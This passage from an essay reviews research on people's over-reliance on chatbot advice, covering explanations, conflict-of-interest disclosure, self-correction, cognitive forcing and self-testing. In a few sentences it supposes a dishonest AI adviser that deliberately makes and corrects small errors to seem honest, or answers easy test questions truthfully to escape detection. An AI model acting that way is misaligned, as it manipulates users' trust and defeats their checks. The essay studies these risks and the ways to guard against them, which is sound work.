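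Researchers still disagree about whether explanations reduce over-reliance. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites studies in which explanations alone did not reduce it and sometimes increased it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites others in which easy-to-digest explanations did reduce it. The checking rule suggests how both could be true. An explanation helps if it makes an error easier to find, as when a chatbot quotes the contract clause it relies on. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, most people will just take it as a sign that the adviser is competent. Fan and colleagues' work on convincing explanations suggests that an adviser used to mislead people can give that impression too.

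### Disclosure and a less human manner

On the leader view, people go wrong because they misjudge an adviser's motives, so the obvious remedy is to tell them who gains from the advice. Sah and colleagues found that people felt pressure to follow the advice when advisers disclosed their own interests, so the disclosure should come from someone else, and people should decide in private.

Good disclosure would also identify the specific advice that a conflict of interest might affect. An adviser with such a conflict still gives plenty of sound advice, and a notice on every answer works like the general warning, if it works at all. If a travel chatbot marked the three hotels that pay it a commission, users would have a reason to check those hotels without a reason to doubt its train times. Salvi and colleagues' "Sponsored" labels were specific in this way and had at most a modest effect, so even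 specific disclosure may need to come with an easy way to check the advice.

Designers could also make chatbots seem less like people. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* cites research in which human-like language raised both trust and reliance, as did presenting the AI as an expert or a companion. Removing these features might lower reliance, but it would not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, according to the paper's title, people relied less on a writing assistant when it was described as having values, but using less of its text is an improvement only if they leave out the worse parts.

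### Apology and self-correction

A chatbot can admit a mistake and correct it. In Sen and Lee's experiment, people who saw the friendly chatbot Drew correct its own false claim rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 when a web page or a second chatbot made the correction. Ratings of Drew's expertise differed by about as much. Some participants took the correction as a sign of honesty. One person who heard the correction from the second chatbot decided that Drew had been friendly only to cover up a lie.

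Sen and Lee recommend that social chatbots correct their own mistakes because this preserves their credibility, though doing so may not improve calibration. A chatbot that catches one error may well catch others, which would be a reason to think better of it. But the researchers planned both Drew's error and its correction, so participants had no real evidence of how often it caught its mistakes. They also received no further advice from Drew, so the experiment can't show whether the higher ratings would have led them to accept more right answers, more wrong ones or both. A dishonest adviser could even make small mistakes on purpose and correct them to look honest.

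Verbal attempts to repair trust seem to become less effective with repetition. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored people's trust after repeated violations, but robots that showed they had improved could end up more trusted than they were at the start. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that whether a repair succeeds also depends on the attitudes of the person receiving it.

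This response is sensible, because an apology for a third wrong answer gives people little reason to expect the fourth answer to be right, whereas a visible improvement gives them some. If designers found wording that restored trust every time, it would make calibration worse.

### Answering first, waiting and checking

If people follow advice because they are busy or don't stop to think, the remedy is to change how they receive it. Doctors already use checklists and pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis, and psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with AI advice:

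- People chose an answer, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.
- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three times in four. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient, with the three forcing designs combined.

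| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI to mislead them. Forcing also barely changed accuracy across all questions. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it. This fits the 100-question example, in which a small loss on the many questions the adviser gets right can cancel a large gain on the few it gets wrong. When the researchers scored the whole task, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that chance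 could explain.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. With the forcing designs, they also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but those differences were not significant. Participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design based on customers' preferences could therefore pick one that leads users to miss more of the AI's errors.

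Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy hard thinking) more than others. This holds for the task as a whole, but both groups gained about equally at identifying the ingredient.

Results with language models are similar. For a third group, Bo and colleagues had GPT-4o set out its reasoning without stating the answer, so that people had to work it out. This group rejected more bad advice on both tasks, but they took longer, and on the jars they were also less likely to make any use of good advice. Answering first is evidently not enough by itself, because every participant in that experiment did so, including those who got ordinary advice, and they still made many mistakes. On the LSAT questions, they were right 36 per cent of the time alone and 46 per cent after advice. They would have reached 62 per cent if they had chosen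 the right answer whenever either they or the model had it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such remedies, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the few methods that helped. It reports that several others had no effect or did harm.

Routine checking removes the choice of whether to check. A pharmacist whose employer requires a second look at every unusual dose will take that look even when busy or when they trust the software completely. Checking everything takes a lot of time, so it makes sense to require checks only where a reliable confidence figure is lowest or a mistake would do the most harm.

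### When the result comes late or never

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers may wait years to find out if the advice was good, and will never learn how the other choice would have turned out, so feedback can't help them with this decision. By the time any feedback comes, the chatbot may run on a different model, and the old result is weak evidence about the new one. Displayed confidence figures and self-correction are also less useful here. Developers need to compare a system's past answers with known results before they can tell whether "90 per cent sure" means anything, and a system can correct an error only after somebody has discovered it.

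Sources still help when users get no feedback, as they did for Theta's users. Much advice that can't be checked as a whole has parts that are easy to check. The person thinking of retraining as a nurse can look up the entry requirements, fees and starting salary that the chatbot gave, and a mistake in any of these is a reason to doubt the rest.

Writing down one's own view before seeing the advice is still worthwhile for people who know something about the subject. So is a second opinion, if it comes from a source unlikely to make the same mistake. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may agree on a wrong answer. An outside source can also still disclose an adviser's conflict of interest, because the conflict exists whether or not anyone learns how the advice turned out.

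People can also create their own feedback by testing a chatbot on related questions whose answers they can look up. Ten questions picked at random have an 89 per cent chance of exposing at least one error if the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, and a 40 per cent chance if it is right 95 per cent of the time. This test quickly exposes a poor adviser, but not a dishonest one that answers the easy questions truthfully. A chatbot that knows the facts about nursing may also still give bad advice about whether to become a nurse.

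The evidence from Theta's users comes from questions whose answers the researchers knew but withheld. When no one knows the right answer, researchers can't count how often people accept correct advice. They could instead plant one known flaw in otherwise sound advice, such as a wrong deadline for joining a pension scheme, and compare how many people catch it under each remedy and how many then reject the sound parts too.
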